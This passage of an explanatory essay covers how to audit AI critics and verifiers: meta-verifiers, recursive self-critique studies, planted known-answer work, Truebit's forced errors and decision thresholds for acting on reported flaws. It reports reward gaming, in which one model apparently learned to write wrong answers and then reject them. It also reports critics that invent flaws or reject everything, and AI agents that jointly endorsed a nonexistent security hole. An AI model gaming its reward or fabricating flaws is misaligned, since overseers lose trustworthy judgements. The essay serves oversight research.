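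The strict rule still helped Kong and colleagues, raising the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejected from 77% to 85%. Shao and colleagues used their vote in place of human labels for the last two rounds of training. They say the vote's labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give the rate of agreement.

### Who checks the checker?

A third model could check the meta-verifier, but it might need checking too. Shao and colleagues argue that judging a named error is easier than finding one. If a critic says that the fifth step of a proof divides by zero, the checker can start with that step, while the critic had to search the whole proof. If the task gets easier at each level, people may be able to do the last check themselves, at least on a sample.

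Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 graduates, who worked on 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. At the first level, people answered the questions. At the second, they compared two people's answers, and at the third, they compared two critiques of those answers. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 66% at the first level to 83% at the second, 91% at the third and 94% at a fourth.

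However, someone who compares two critiques also benefits from the work of four other people. Wen and colleagues therefore compared this person with a majority vote that took about as much effort. In mathematics, judging critiques led to the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 87% for a vote among critiques and 82% for a vote among answers. In three of the other four subjects, judging critiques beat a vote among critiques by less than three percentage points, and in the fourth there was no difference. With 64 questions, three points is about two questions. The results support Shao and colleagues' reply only weakly, and they measure whether people reached the right answer, not whether they recognised a false objection.

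Extra levels were less useful when an AI model wrote the critiques. On difficult mathematics questions, people were right 44% of the time without help, 69% when they judged a model's answers and 70% when they judged its critiques. At the next level, their accuracy fell to 66%. Wen and colleagues also found that AI models were poor at criticising critiques, though the models they tested are now old.

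More checkers won't help if they all have the same weakness. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system from the chip company NVIDIA that was entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's own panel of AI checkers and a separate jury of AI models both estimated its score at about 32 points out of 42, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two proofs that earned only one point each, and the researchers suspect a "shared blind spot". Two proofs are little evidence, and here the checkers missed flaws instead of inventing them. But AI agents can also share the opposite mistake, as they did when they unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security hole in OpenSSL.

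Sometimes a developer can test a critique by its results instead of asking another model to judge it. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its answer to a mathematics problem after reading a critique. The critique earned an extra reward if the revised answer was right, which a program could check. This made the model better at both solving problems and judging solutions. The test can still reward a bad critique, since the model may correct its answer in spite of it. Most work outside mathematics and programming also has no answer that a program can check.

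### Planting work with a known answer

An employer can also audit critics by giving them some work whose quality she already knows. She needs to include sound work to catch critics who invent flaws, and flawed work to catch those who approve everything without looking. If she includes only flawed work, a critic who rejects everything will pass unless someone reads the reasons given.

Exposing an occasional fabricator can take many planted items. A reviewer who invents a flaw in one sound program in ten has a 35% chance of reviewing ten planted sound programs without a false alarm. With 30 programs, his chance falls to 4%.

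Planted work makes penalties more effective, because the employer can't be fooled about an item whose answer she knows. Suppose a reviewer earns $500 for each flaw the employer accepts, the employer believes 20% of invented flaws, and one sound program in twenty is planted. Inventing a flaw in a sound program then earns the reviewer $95 on average. A penalty of more than $1,900 for each invented flaw in a planted program would remove the profit, even if the employer detected no other invented flaws.

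It is easy to insert a bug into a program but hard to find a program that is certain to have none, because one with no known bugs may still have an undiscovered one. If a reviewer reports a bug like that, the employer will penalise him for a correct report unless he can appeal.

#### Truebit's forced errors

A critic who almost never sees a flaw has little reason to keep looking, as in the blockchain systems where deposits deter nearly all false claims. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) designed Truebit around this problem in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. In Truebit, someone pays a stranger, called the solver, to run a long calculation. Other people can check the result and challenge it, and a procedure much like the bisection game settles any dispute.

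Teutsch and Reitwießner offer a bounty for catching errors and make sure that there are errors to find. In about one task in a thousand, the system requires the solver to submit a wrong answer, pays him for it and would penalise him for a right one. Whoever catches this "forced error" wins a jackpot. They had considered a bounty without forced errors, but people won't look for errors if they don't expect to find any. They had also considered paying people a fee to check results, but someone could collect the fee without checking anything.

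If each check costs $1, a person who checks every task spends about $1,000 for every forced error. The jackpot has to be larger than that, and larger still if several people might share it. Without forced errors, if genuine ones occurred once in a million tasks, the bounty would have to exceed $1 million.

Such a large prize attracts people who want to win it without checking. For example, a solver who knows his error is forced could tell a friend. Forced errors therefore have to look random to everyone else, and solvers need a reason to keep quiet about them. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing forced errors with several solvers who each submit an answer, so that any disagreement triggers a check. This avoids the jackpot, but each solver has to do the whole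 calculation.

Truebit doesn't need to test its critics with planted correct work, because its dispute procedure already exposes anyone who challenges a correct result. Reviewers of essays or scientific papers face no such procedure, so auditing them only with flawed work would encourage them to object.

#### Sound work in training

The same applies to AI critics in training. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained mostly on wrong solutions tended to call every solution wrong. They prevented this by balancing right and wrong solutions in the training data, much as Kong and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding sound proofs.

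A critic shouldn't supply the work used to train it. In one of Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote answers and then judged them, but was rewarded only for its judgements. It appeared to learn to write wrong answers and then reject them all, which made its judgements correct but useless for training. The problem disappeared when the researchers used a fixed set of answers written in advance.

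### How sure should the judge be?

Even a well-audited critic will raise some objections that may or may not be true. Let p be the probability that a reported flaw is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Acting on the report costs (1 − p)F on average, because it does harm only if the report is false. Ignoring it costs pM. The judge should therefore act if:

pM > (1 − p)F

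This is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a company receives a report of a security flaw in its payment software. Investigating a false report costs $500, and ignoring a real flaw costs $49,500 on average. The threshold is 500/(500 + 49,500), so the company should investigate any report with more than a 1% chance of being true.

Suppose an employer is deciding whether to dismiss a cashier accused of theft. Dismissing an innocent cashier would do $90,000 of harm and keeping a thief would do $10,000, so the employer should dismiss the cashier only if the accusation is more than 90% likely to be true. If it is 30% likely, the employer should probably check the till records but not dismiss anyone yet. A judge can therefore set a low threshold for a cheap investigation and a high one for a serious penalty. Requiring strong evidence before investigating can shut out true accusations, as American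 securities law seems to have done with some investors' lawsuits.

An increase in false reports lowers p but doesn't change the threshold. In the earlier flood of fabricated bug reports, the share of accepted reports that were true fell from 83% to 31%. If F and M are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the company should act on accepted reports before the flood but would need more evidence for each one afterwards.

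### Setting the threshold in training

A developer can change how readily a critic objects without making it any better at recognising flaws. McAleese and colleagues did this with CriticGPT after training, by changing the bonus for longer critiques. Yang, Wang and colleagues did it during training, by changing how much a small model earned for recognising right and wrong answers to mathematics problems:

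| Reward for recognising a right answer | Reward for recognising a wrong answer | The model should object if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |

The last column follows from the threshold rule. The model loses the reward for recognising a right answer when it raises a false alarm, and the reward for recognising a wrong answer when it misses an error, so these rewards replace F and M.

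With the larger reward for recognising wrong answers, the model approved fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, as the rule predicts. In the paper's terms, this is higher precision and lower recall, because an approval counts as a positive result. If reported flaws are counted as the positives instead, recall went up and false alarms became more common.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision

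The rule of Trębacz and colleagues for when OpenAI's code reviewer should comment also counts the human effort of checking the comment. If that effort costs V, the threshold becomes:

p > (F + V) / (F + M)

Suppose that a missed bug costs $100, a false alarm does $20 of harm and checking a comment costs $10. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than 25% sure. If checking a comment costs more than missing the bug, the reviewer shouldn't comment even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, where a correct comment may be worth less than the time it takes to read.

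OpenAI accepted lower recall so that programmers would keep reading the comments. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 of 100 bugs but raises 320 false alarms, and programmers read a quarter of its comments. They will see about 20 of the bugs. If another reviewer finds 50 bugs with 10 false alarms, and programmers read 90% of its comments, they will see about 45, so the less thorough reviewer is more useful.

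Users can adjust how strict a critic is with written guidelines that tell it to report only the most critical faults or as many as possible. But a better-informed critic faces less of a trade-off between finding faults and avoiding false alarms. When the researchers let a model read the whole codebase and run the code, it found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

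Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That rate doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because programmers may follow a mistaken suggestion to avoid an argument or ignore a correct one that doesn't seem worth the trouble. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. That mistake is more dangerous when the reviewer omits low-confidence comments.

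The balance is different when a critic only supplies rewards for training another model, because nobody has to read what it writes. The critic in *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. If it rejects a successful attempt, the agent misses one chance to learn, whereas accepting a failed attempt makes the agent more likely to repeat the failure. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that once a critic accepts most successful attempts, it is worth rejecting a few more of them to let fewer failures through. They call an accepted failure a "false positive", so in their paper, avoiding false positives means rejecting attempts more often.

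Trębacz and colleagues also prefer over-sensitive critics in training, and use a separate critic for human readers. They warn that a model trained too hard to pass an automated check may learn to write in an overly cautious or stylised way.

### Real flaws that a second check removes

A check on false alarms will also dismiss some real flaws. Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, measured how many. They had an AI agent write rules for static analysis, which searches programs for security flaws without running them. A stronger model reviewed what the rules flagged and listed the findings it judged to be false. The agent could then rewrite a rule so that it no longer flagged the code, or argue that the finding was real. Neither model had access to the right answers.

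In one case, the checker dismissed a warning about a program that used Python's ordinary random number generator to create a login cookie. It reasoned that 256 random bits were enough. The agent replied that this generator was not secure, and the checker agreed and reinstated the warning.

Over eight runs on a set of test programs, the agent removed 665 findings that the checker had marked as doubtful. Of these, 568 (85%) were false alarms and 97 were real vulnerabilities. The share of correct removals varied from 68% to 100% between runs. The paper also reports that the checker underestimated the precision of the rules in every run. It describes this as erring on the safe side, but in security work this may be the more dangerous error, because a checker that rejects warnings too readily will dismiss real vulnerabilities.

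Removing the 665 findings avoided 568 false alarms but missed 97 vulnerabilities, or about 5.9 false alarms avoided for each miss. Removing them was the right decision if missing a vulnerability costs three times as much as investigating a false alarm, but if it costs ten times as much, the company would have been better off keeping them all.

When Melo and colleagues left out the checker, average precision fell from 78% to 64% and recall rose from 73% to 83%. Neither change was statistically significant, because they ran this version only five times.

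Their checker also looked for flaws that the rules had missed, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier was not meant to do. It reported 159 suspected flaws, and 61% of them were real. A company could use the same approach to recover some of the valid findings that a strict check rejects, by having someone recheck a sample of the dismissed findings.
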